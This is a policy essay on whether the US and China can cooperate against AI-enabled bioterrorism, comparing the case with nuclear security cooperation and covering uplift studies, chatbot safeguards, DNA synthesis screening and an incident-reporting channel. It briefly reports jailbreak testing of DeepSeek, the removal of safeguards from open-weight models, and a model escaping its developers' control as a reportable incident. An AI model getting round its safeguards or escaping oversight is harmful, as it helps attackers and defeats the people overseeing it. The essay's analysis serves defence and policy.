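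Complex locks also require tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. For example, an engineer may know from experience which parts fail after years in storage without having a rule that covers every case. Passing on such knowledge requires long conversations and often working side by side.

These conversations are risky for both sides. A lock built into a warhead has to suit that warhead, so the American expert may reveal how American weapons work, and the foreign expert may reveal a weakness in his country's weapons. The country receiving the lock also has to trust that it will open in a war. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials feared American devices would contain a hidden "kill switch". Experts who have worked together for years can better judge what a colleague needs to know and when a question goes too far.

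American and Russian weapons scientists had built up this experience since 1988. In 1994 their governments set up the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which let the scientists share unclassified information on preventing accidents and unauthorised use. American and Chinese laboratories held joint workshops for only about three years before the Cox Report ended them.

The comparison weakens several simpler explanations. Hostility alone did not prevent sharing, since the Americans told the Soviets about simple locks in the years of the Berlin and Cuban missile crises. Friendship was not enough to secure it, since Pakistan became an American partner after September 2001. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises both China and Russia as nuclear powers, so it cannot explain why the United States treated them differently, although American officials cited it when they refused China.

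But with only four cases, Ding's study cannot fully separate the effect of the experts' trust from that of the politics around them. Russia in 1994 was weak and fairly friendly, and Americans were afraid of losing track of its weapons. The same conditions had allowed the laboratories to build their relationship. The study is therefore stronger evidence that sharing complex technology requires trust between experts than that experts can create the opportunity to share it.

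RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the history of the locks, that contact between experts now may make cooperation possible later. But it warns that helping make Chinese AI safer could also make it more capable, and suggests that discussing how to report incidents may be less risky than working together on the technology.

### Who came to trust whom?

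Much of the disagreement over spillover comes from using the word "trust" for relations between individuals, agencies and governments alike. The evidence is strongest for trust between individual experts. Dozens of American and Russian scientists contributed to *Doomed to Cooperate*, Hecker's history of their work. After Russia annexed Crimea, the Russian nuclear scientist Nikolai Ponomarev-Stepnoi told the Pulitzer Center that the two countries should cooperate "regardless of anything happening in Ukraine". According to a *Physics Today* review of the book, such relationships can overcome obstacles that defeat officials negotiating from headquarters.

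Scientists who enjoyed the work were probably more likely to write about it, and praising a foreign colleague carries little risk. Stronger evidence of trust would be experts taking risks for one another, for instance by revealing a security flaw at their own site before any agreement required it. Researchers could also survey scientists before and after a project and compare them with similar scientists who did not take part.

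The best evidence on trust between agencies comes from Rosatom. It stayed in the partnership in 2013 when the Russian Defence Ministry left, and in 2015 it praised the suspended working group with the Energy Department as "very efficient". But Rosatom had more to gain from foreign business than the army did, and it carried out the order to end the security work. Its treatment of Norway suggests that it had given access largely in return for payment. Norway had helped secure Russian nuclear waste for nearly three decades when it froze its funding over the invasion of Ukraine. Nilsen (2022) reports that Rosatom then shut the Norwegians out of the projects. An agency that trusted its partner might have continued to allow access after the funding stopped, or at least urged its own government to permit it.

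The evidence that joint work builds trust between governments is very weak. After more than 20 years of it, the Russian Foreign Ministry said it could not trust the Americans with the security of Russian nuclear sites, the subject on which the two countries had cooperated most. Relations might have deteriorated even faster without the joint work, but nobody has shown this. To prove that trust spread to other subjects, a historian would need an example of a government making a concession on one of them that it had previously refused, and records showing that a joint project had changed its leaders' minds. The Joint Verification Experiment may be the nearest case, but it concerned the same subject as the treaty it helped. It also worked by showing that instruments could measure the other side's explosions, which made trust less necessary.

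## 2023 to 2026: AI-enabled bioterrorism enters US–China talks

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open talks on AI at their November 2023 summit in San Francisco, after most official US–China work on nuclear security had stopped. Fudan University traces the present dialogue to that summit. Since then, the two governments have said far more in public about nuclear weapons and human control than about biology. Most of the discussion of bioterrorism has come from AI developers, who test their own models for bioterrorism risk, and from experts in Track II dialogues.

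### Chatbots and design tools

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in ordinary language and can help a novice understand a technical paper or work out why an experiment failed. Biological design tools propose new molecules, such as proteins, and are mostly useful to people who already know how to make and test them. The worry is therefore that chatbots could enable more people to attempt an attack, and that design tools could help a skilled attacker make something more harmful than anything found in nature.

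Biological design tools have advanced quickly. *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models* (King et al., 2025) describes using AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs tested, 16 produced working viruses. These viruses cannot infect people, and the developers of the underlying model had left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of its training data. The researchers were also specialists with a well-equipped laboratory, but expertise may matter less in future because a chatbot could run such tools for a user who does not understand them.

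### Better on paper than at the bench

Uplift is how much an AI system adds to a person's ability to cause harm. Written tests suggest that chatbots already have enough knowledge to provide substantial uplift. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists with internet access answered 22% correctly in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model got 44% and outscored 94% of the virologists.

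That test compared a model with experts, so it did not measure how much the model would help a person. In 2025 Anthropic gave people up to two days to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had its model Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Each group had about ten people, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere, compared novices with and without chatbots on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Those with chatbots were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had also attempted. Nearly 90% said they had little difficulty getting risky information despite the models' safeguards.

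The results were very different in a laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and chatbots. They had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble part of the work of making a virus. Only four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

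The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

The trial supports the long-standing argument that laboratory skill is the real barrier to making biological weapons. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that this work depends on tacit knowledge and well-managed teams, which a terrorist cannot get online. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological weapons failed. A chatbot may help a novice write a convincing plan that the novice still cannot carry out.

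But the trial does not show that the danger is small. It used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced several times, and its estimate is uncertain enough that chatbots could have more than doubled the chance of success on a typical task. Nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks in eight weeks, although these tasks covered only part of what an attacker would need. A terrorist group could also recruit a trained biologist, who would already have many of the skills the novices lacked. Chatbots probably remove much of the difficulty of planning and an uncertain amount of the difficulty of the work itself.

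### Safeguards in the two countries

American developers took precautions before the laboratory evidence was available. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with tighter security and filters against questions about biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model would give novices significant help. In July 2025, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological risk as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

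Newer models still have these filters. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that block sensitive questions about biology and hacking, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

Outsiders know less about the safeguards on leading Chinese models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in February 2025 that a DeepSeek model had done worse than almost any other in tests for dangerous biological information, because it blocked none of it. He added that he did not think the model was dangerous yet.

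The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published the results of a broader test that September. When its testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The comparison was not specific to biology.

Chinese institutions have acknowledged the danger. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models and could not rule out that most of them belonged in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risks. In this zone, the middle of three levels, developers should add protections and control who can use the model. Official Chinese guidance from September 2025 also lists the spread of knowledge about biological weapons among AI's risks.

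All this evidence about Chinese models is more than a year old, and newer models may be better protected. But almost all Chinese models are open-weight, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, so anyone can download one and remove its safeguards.

### Geneva and Lima

The first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted into politics and trade.

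Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* gives a slightly different account, in which several Chinese technical ministries played a supporting role. The Chinese government apparently saw the talks as a way to steady relations, as climate talks had been, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. If this is right, sending better-matched experts would not have been enough, because the two governments had different reasons for talking.

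In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese contributors to Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, calls the agreement "largely symbolic" but thinks it showed that the two countries could still agree about unacceptable risks.

MacCarthy and Schonander consider the Lima statement a good model for future understandings, because each government declared a policy it wanted anyway and neither made its promise conditional on the other's. This resembles what ChinaTalk calls demonstrated cooperation, except that neither side could see whether the other was keeping its word.

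### The 2026 summits

The two governments returned to talks because of hacking rather than biology. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this announcement the turning point.

At their Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese spokesman who confirmed the talks but spoke only of developing and governing AI for the common good.

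The talks began in September as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue held through the trade channel. Using this channel gave AI the attention of senior officials, but their main business was tariffs and investment. It also made AI safety more likely to become mixed up with trade disputes, as had happened in Geneva.

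Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. They agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. They scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs but said some experts valued the working groups.

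The two sides used different names for the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but Chinese state media still call it artificial intelligence. The two sides also differed on how many countries should take part. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that three days after the summit, China's Foreign Ministry said it wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

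### The November round

In early October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, described what the November round might discuss in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It said the two sides needed to agree on what counts as a major risk and on rules for reporting incidents, such as a model escaping its developers' control. They would also have to decide how quickly to report an incident and what should happen to a government that did not. The article mentioned deepfakes and public safety but not biology. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could act first if the US federal government was slow.

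Officials gave few details in October and early November. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the first meeting would take place and who would attend, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman referred the question to the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. On 10 November US secretary of state Marco Rubio said that the two sides had talked at a technical level, "but we don't have anything to announce on it", and called the matter "a work in progress", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

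Bessent was more optimistic that day, saying he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as ChinaTechNews reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the next meeting between Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue.

That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips earlier that week, so the dispute over chips did not prevent the agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called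 for closer coordination against AI's safety risks.

It is unclear whether the separate November round took place. Neither Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen nor Xinhua's report mentions one. Gilad Abiri's Caixin article of 24 November 2026, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the next dialogue as due that month.

Biology is also missing from both accounts of the Shenzhen meeting. It could still come up in talks about testing models before release, since biological risk is one of the main things American developers test for. But neither government has told its public that it is working with its rival against bioterrorism, though both have had several chances to do so.

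### What the experts propose

Unofficial, or Track II, discussions have been more specific. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track II dialogue on AI since October 2019. An essay from the Tsinghua center names biology as an area of shared risk and warns that small groups or even individuals could gain abilities once limited to advanced state laboratories.

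In Brookings' collection of essays by members of both delegations, Kyle Chan proposes that the two countries agree on common safety guidelines for AI models, including limits on the information they give users about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. He wants to prevent "safety arbitrage", a weakest-link problem in which terrorists look for whichever country's models have the loosest restrictions. Neither side would have to reveal much, because a company can refuse to answer a question without explaining to a foreign rival how its filter works.

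Chan also suggests that the governments share information about people who have tried to misuse AI. They could exchange examples of prompts and answers, patterns of behaviour, likely aims and the identities of those involved. Sharing identities would cause the most trouble, because the two countries have never agreed on who is a terrorist, and an American report on a Uyghur user could put that person's relatives in danger. Sharing successful prompts would show a rival how to get around the safeguards on American models. Sharing descriptions of suspicious behaviour, without names or exact prompts or answers, would avoid most of both problems.

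Chan's last proposal is for emergency contacts, both official and informal. Terrorists might attack one country and make it look as if the other was responsible, and a direct line would let officials check before they retaliated. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September could serve this purpose. He recommends using such a line regularly in quiet periods, so that the people at each end know each other before a crisis.

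Two Chinese members of the dialogue support Chan's ideas, with conditions. Qi Haotian wants cooperation to focus on specific dangers, such as the misuse of AI to design pathogens, without requiring agreement on political values. Qi also wants the two countries to proceed in small steps, such as adopting basic safeguards in parallel, allowing limited exchanges between regulators and researchers, and working through hypothetical crises in Track II meetings. Measures against misuse, Qi adds, must not hold back legitimate development or widen the technological gap between rich and poor countries.

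Zheng doubts that the two countries can solve the problem alone, because terrorists could use models from elsewhere. Zheng therefore argues that any bilateral understanding should lead to wider rules through the United Nations. Zheng also opposes broad bans on sharing technology and wants governments to concentrate on the most catastrophic uses.

Safeguards on chatbots could meet the Chinese conditions fairly easily, because they restrict only a small number of answers. American controls on chips would be much harder to reconcile with those conditions. Bessent and other American officials see the controls as necessary to keep the American lead, but Qi's condition on development appears to rule out such measures, at least as part of a safety agreement.

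Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings thinks Chan's proposals make sense but questions whether they will be enough. Laboratories and computers are harder to monitor than missile silos, and he expects such measures to work only if the major powers stop directing advanced technologies against each other. He therefore ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a way to coexist. But some of the proposals, such as parallel safeguards, would reduce the danger even if the rivalry continued, so there is reason to negotiate about chatbots before a Taiwan settlement.

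### Which precedents they cite

Advocates of engagement cite different precedents. Chan cites earlier US–China work on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs to show that the two countries can share information about criminals, though he admits that this work was limited. Xi said in Shenzhen that cooperation on drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud had produced results. Qi prefers the example of public health, in which laboratories, governments and companies warn one another about outbreaks.

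Zheng examines the nuclear precedent most closely. The system that kept nuclear weapons from terrorists depended on tight control of materials, on governments policing their own companies and citizens, and on agreement among the major powers that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng argues that this system cannot simply be transferred to AI, which is cheap, widely available and mostly in commercial hands. O'Hanlon cites the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of inspections as a warning.

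None of these writers claims that past cooperation made the rivals trust each other in general. They cite it to support narrower claims, for which the evidence is stronger.

### The case against talking

Critics fear that safety talks will leak useful knowledge. The danger is greatest for methods that make AI systems more reliable, since a model that follows instructions better is also more useful to an army or a company. MacCarthy and Schonander would still include such methods in the dialogue. They would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda, which protects the most valuable assets but not the methods. Starting with test results and incident reports would be safer.

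Another objection is that a rival may use talks to gain time. Lewis suspects China of this. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators suspect the United States, saying the Trump administration wanted the September talks because it feared losing its lead.

Some American proposals give China reason to be wary. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, supports both tighter export controls and safety agreements that would "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", along with modest ones on American models. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that the two sides should use the dialogue to take precautions in parallel, without making them conditional on the other's, rather than to negotiate. They adopt this idea from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. A government cannot easily use such talks to slow its rival down, because neither side has promised to stop anything.

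The best-supported objection is that talks yield only statements. In three years the two presidents have produced declarations about human control, a promised dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He rejected global regulation of AI in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

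In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials offer a different defence of talks. They argue that talks are worthwhile even without an agreement, because the United States can learn from them how far China has advanced and where it is vulnerable. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say less.

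## How AI-enabled bioterrorism differs from loose nuclear material

Zheng, writing for Brookings, is right that governments cannot simply transfer the nuclear system to AI. Some differences between the nuclear and AI cases make the United States and China need each other's help more, but also make that help harder to check.

### Uranium and files

Few countries have the plants to make fissile material. American and Russian teams could seal it in containers and count the containers again a year later. An AI model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its answers, are only a file. A thief can copy the file without removing the original, so no inventory would show a loss. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall every copy.

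This weakens the case for a programme like Nunn–Lugar, which locked up or removed what already existed, and strengthens the case for agreeing on precautions early, because a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data or keep the weights private only before releasing the model.

Custody is also different. Governments owned the Soviet and American weapons plants and could order their managers to admit visitors. In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith points out that private companies develop most advanced AI, and that volunteers modify open-weight models under pseudonyms on public websites with no formal oversight. American officials have suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*.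 Without laws to back such a request, each government would be passing on promises it could not enforce. However, Chan notes that American and Chinese companies develop and run the vast majority of the top models. The two governments therefore have authority over most of the leading developers, even if they have not fully used it.

### Ninety sites and ten models

Partial safeguards reduce risk much more for nuclear material than for AI models. If 100 sites hold equal amounts of material, thieves strike at random, and good security stops every theft, then securing 90 sites removes 90% of the risk. But if ten AI models can give a terrorist the same dangerous help and nine refuse, the terrorist can use the tenth, so the safeguards on the other nine do not reduce the risk.

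The results differ because the example assumes that thieves, unlike the terrorist, strike at random. Real thieves can sometimes choose their site. If half of them know which ten sites are unguarded and go there, while the rest strike at random, 55% of the original thefts succeed (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1). Random theft is still a fairly reasonable assumption for nuclear material. Anyone can switch chatbots in a minute, but the most likely nuclear thieves in Russia were employees, who steal where they work and cannot easily move from a guarded plant to an unguarded one.

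The gloomy result for AI also depends on the ten models being equally useful. Suppose a biological attack would succeed once in 1,000 attempts without AI, twice with the unguarded model and three times with any of the other nine. Guarding the nine cuts the rate from three in 1,000 to two, which removes half of the risk AI added. The unguarded model's successor may be as good as the nine within months, but governments could use that time to improve other defences.

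Searching for the weak model may also be risky. Suppose that one of ten models is unguarded, and that a terrorist who does not know which one tries them in random order. Each refusal brings a 30% chance that the company's report leads to an arrest. The terrorist is equally likely to meet anywhere from zero to nine refusals first, so the chance of reaching the unguarded model without being caught is (1 − 0.7¹⁰) ÷ (10 × 0.3), or about 32%. Under these assumptions, reports from the guarded models stop about two-thirds of attempts.

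Open-weight models make reports of suspicious users much less useful. A terrorist can use published safety tests to find which models refuse least, then run one on a private computer where no company sees the questions. The reports would therefore mostly catch careless people, though that includes many criminals.

An agreement limited to the United States and China would be most useful while their models are clearly better than everyone else's. If a third country had an unguarded model that was nearly as good, guarding every American and Chinese model would do little to reduce the risk of bioterrorism.

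### Breweries and laboratories

Satellites can find the large plants that make fissile material, and detectors can pick up its radiation at a gate. O'Hanlon observes that biological laboratories and computers lack such "large, distinctive physical footprints". James Lewis of CEPA recalls that early attempts to restrict biological weapons even considered breweries, because brewing equipment can also be used to make such weapons. He also cites the pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that the United States bombed after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show weapons work. The American accusation concerned nerve gas, not germs as Lewis writes, but the United States' mistake still shows how easily outsiders can misjudge what a medicine factory is making.

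O'Hanlon suggests "societal verification" of what leading scientists do, which would rely partly on colleagues and other outsiders to notice suspicious work. This would probably not expose a well-run state programme, since most of Vector's own employees did not know what the institute was for.

The lack of a physical footprint seriously weakens the case for arms control between the United States and China, but it weakens the case for cooperation against terrorists much less, because each government already wants to find terrorists on its own territory. The United States benefits when Chinese police stop an attack, even if it has not inspected every Chinese laboratory.

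### Two governments that can pay

The United States could buy access to Russian sites because Russia was nearly bankrupt. China does not need the money, so American officials cannot buy access to its laboratories. China is also a stronger competitor than Russia was, which makes both governments more wary of the other benefiting most from cooperation. Russian officials came to resent receiving aid and lacking equal access to American sites, but the United States and China could avoid both complaints if each paid its own costs and made the same commitments.

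Both countries also have military reasons to study AI and biology. American and Russian generals could let specialists guard plutonium without giving up any weapons they wanted to keep, but an army that wants to defend against engineered germs may need an AI model that answers questions a public chatbot refuses. Each government will therefore probably exempt its own military laboratories from any common safeguards, and the other will wonder what those laboratories are doing. This weakens the case for broad limits on research but hardly affects the case for limiting what the public can buy or what public chatbots will answer.

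AI also changes much faster than nuclear security. A fence designed in 1994 was still useful in 2008, so a project could survive years of argument over access. Lewis notes that the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement to limit missile exports, could set thresholds for range and payload, whereas nobody yet understands AI well enough to write thresholds that will last. A treaty that named particular models or test scores would soon be outdated. A promise to test each new model before release would last longer, and frequent meetings would matter more than they did in the nuclear case.

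### Why DNA is a checkpoint

The two problems are most alike once a terrorist moves from planning to physical work. Pathogens and the equipment that grows them are physical, like plutonium. Either country could be the victim, and a contagious pathogen released in one could reach the other. Qi argues that AI design tools are most dangerous when combined with weak laboratory oversight, easy cross-border access to materials and practical know-how shared online. Governments can therefore reduce the danger without controlling every AI model.

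A terrorist can choose among AI models but cannot skip a necessary step in an attack. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting a workable plan, a 20% chance of then obtaining the DNA and a 10% chance of then producing the germ. The overall chance of success is 1%. A free AI model that makes the plan certain doubles this to 2%. Checks that halve the chance of obtaining the DNA bring it back to 1%, even though the model is still available. This example assumes the model helps only with the plan and the attacker has to buy DNA, and neither will always be true.

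Synthesis screening means checking DNA orders and the customers who place them. The supplier's software compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the supplier checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. Benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in a customer's own laboratory, need a similar check built in.

Mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening has unusually wide support among companies. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter calling for American legislation, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and by leaders of American DNA makers. The DNA makers were asking for rules on themselves, while the AI companies have an obvious interest in a check that somebody else carries out.

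### American rules and Chinese lists

The US government first issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010 and later made screening a condition of federal research funding. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) explains that an executive order canceled this condition in mid-2025, leaving the future of screening uncertain. The White House published a replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

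Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes what certification requires. Suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

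American specialists welcomed the policy but found many gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which summarises reporting by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that the policy does not cover pieces shorter than the 50-nucleotide minimum or buyers without federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it applies only in the United States and does not cover the benchtop machines already in laboratories. She added that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted whether NIST would have enough money for the work.

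Congress could close the gap for private buyers. NTI wants it to combine two pending bills into a law covering every supplier that sells to American or foreign customers. NTI also wants NIST to test the software against AI-designed sequences, which may not closely resemble any known pathogen.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, relies on lists of equipment and biological agents that buyers must register so that officials can trace them. Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025) argue in *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening* that synthesis now produces genes and microbes that are hard to classify, and that screening should supplement and perhaps gradually replace fixed lists. Chinese specialists were still making this case in September 2025, which suggests that China did not require every supplier to screen every order at the time.

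Neither the United States nor China could close the gap in DNA synthesis screening alone. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson et al., 2026) cites a survey of more than 700 known DNA providers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have publicly identifiable screening. Many of the others are in poorer countries whose governments have not yet considered the subject. The United States and China could therefore pay for screening there, much as they worked together to replace bomb-grade reactor fuel in Ghana and Nigeria.

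Trade might spread screening without any agreement. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that under mandatory American rules, suppliers that refuse to screen would lose the world's largest market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also expects market access to achieve some of what diplomacy otherwise would, and describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. This would work for Chinese companies that export to the United States, but a company that sells only in China would lose nothing by refusing to screen.

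Even incomplete screening can deter terrorists if they do not know who screens. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target for more than 80% of suppliers to check both orders and customers by 2030. It also calls for policies that make it hard for a terrorist to tell which suppliers might let an order through. Suppose there are many suppliers, 80% of them screen, and each one that screens catches a terrorist's order and gets the buyer arrested a quarter of the time. A terrorist who chooses suppliers at random then has a 50% chance of finding a lax one before being caught, compared with 100% for a terrorist who knows which suppliers are lax.

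Secrecy of this kind conflicts with the need to prove compliance. American researchers must be able to find out which suppliers are certified, and a terrorist might use the same information to guess which are not. To convince each other that their suppliers screen orders, Washington and Beijing would do better to exchange overall pass rates than to publish the names of suppliers that failed.

### What safety help can give away

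In January 2025, RAND advised the United States to discuss procedures with China instead of sharing technology, out of concern that many safety methods also make AI more capable. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can teach it to refuse a dangerous request or to follow Communist Party ideology. A test of how well a model attacks computers could also help train it to attack them. Research into how models work internally has, in a few cases, inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who cannot buy enough advanced chips.

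Tests of an AI model's knowledge of dangerous biology are much riskier to share than simple nuclear locks were. A set of difficult questions about pathogens with correct answers is a good way to find out whether a model is dangerous, but a military laboratory could use it as training material, and a terrorist could read the answers.

RAND also warns that safer technology can encourage riskier use, because an army is more likely to rely on AI it can control. It adds that the United States might learn from Chinese procedures. All three Chinese regulations on AI systems then in force required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea.

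RAND acknowledges the objection that skilled Chinese researchers will eventually discover most of the same methods, but answers that a lead of even a few months could be valuable. A stronger objection is that withholding the filter to protect the American lead makes Americans less safe. Procedures alone do not make a model refuse anything, so a Chinese company with a good risk policy but a poor filter may still leave its model unguarded, and Americans would be among the potential victims.

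RAND's advice makes sense for general methods, such as those that make a model more reliable at every task. It is too cautious about narrow biology filters, which recognise dangerous questions and do little to improve a model's other abilities. The United States could share how such a filter works without revealing its best test questions. But this would have limited benefit, because users can remove filters from open-weight models.

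### Testing the proposals

The table compares five proposed measures. It assumes that each government shares no more than the measure needs.

| Measure | What a rival could learn | Could the rival check it? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common safeguards | Which subjects each side restricts | Yes for public chatbots, no for military models | Simple nuclear locks |
| Warnings about users | Names and methods of detection | Rarely | Counterterrorism after 2001 |
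| DNA screening standards | Which sequences worry each side | Yes, with test orders | Quality tests of smallpox vaccine |
| Incident notices | Weaknesses in a developer's models | Only if the incident becomes visible abroad | Reporting outbreaks to the WHO |
| Joint exercises | How quickly each side responds | Partly, by taking part | Counter-piracy exercises |

Shared safeguards are easy to check because anyone can question a public chatbot. American testers have already done this with DeepSeek without Chinese permission. The two governments could agree on which subjects a model should refuse to discuss and let companies decide how. But people can remove a model's safeguards once its weights are public, so an agreement would also have to cover decisions about releasing weights. China would probably resist that, since many of its leading models are open-weight.

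Warnings about users have the worst precedent. Goldsmith recommends that American biological intelligence work mainly with allies but not rule out exchanges with China. China and the United States have long disagreed over who is a terrorist, but they could avoid much of that dispute by limiting warnings to specific acts. An attempt to buy smallpox DNA under a false name is alarming whatever the buyer's politics. Such a warning would still be hard to verify, just as the FBI had trouble verifying Chinese claims about the training camp in Xinjiang, but police could at least look for a record of the order.

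Screening standards do best on these criteria. An inspector can check a supplier by sending a harmless order that should trigger an alarm, much as laboratories once tested Soviet vaccine. NIST already plans to test American suppliers. But an unannounced order from Chinese officials to an American company might look like a real attack, so the two sides would need to agree on the method or use a neutral body. Sharing a full list of dangerous sequences would also help a weapons designer, but the most obvious ones are already public.

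China has recently accepted a comparable control on chemicals used to make fentanyl. ABC News reports that in September the United States welcomed China's decision to restrict exports of two more of them. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that the convention and a Security Council resolution already oblige states to control synthetic DNA. If so, the two governments could present screening as meeting an existing obligation, although the convention has no inspectors to check compliance. Wormuth, who heads NTI, wants biosecurity placed high on the agenda for the AI talks.

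Incident notices have made the most diplomatic progress. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and that the talks excluded chip export controls. Six days later both governments announced plans to set up a channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted in mid-November that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

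A government could send a useful notice without revealing much. For example, it could name a model that had begun to answer dangerous questions without explaining how users had made it do so. A company that ran the model on its own computers could fix the fault before the notice went out, but if the model was open-weight, the notice could only help the other country prepare. Under any such system, nobody could verify that a government that sent no notice had nothing to report. The Soviet government was able to hide the Aralsk outbreak from the WHO for the same reason.

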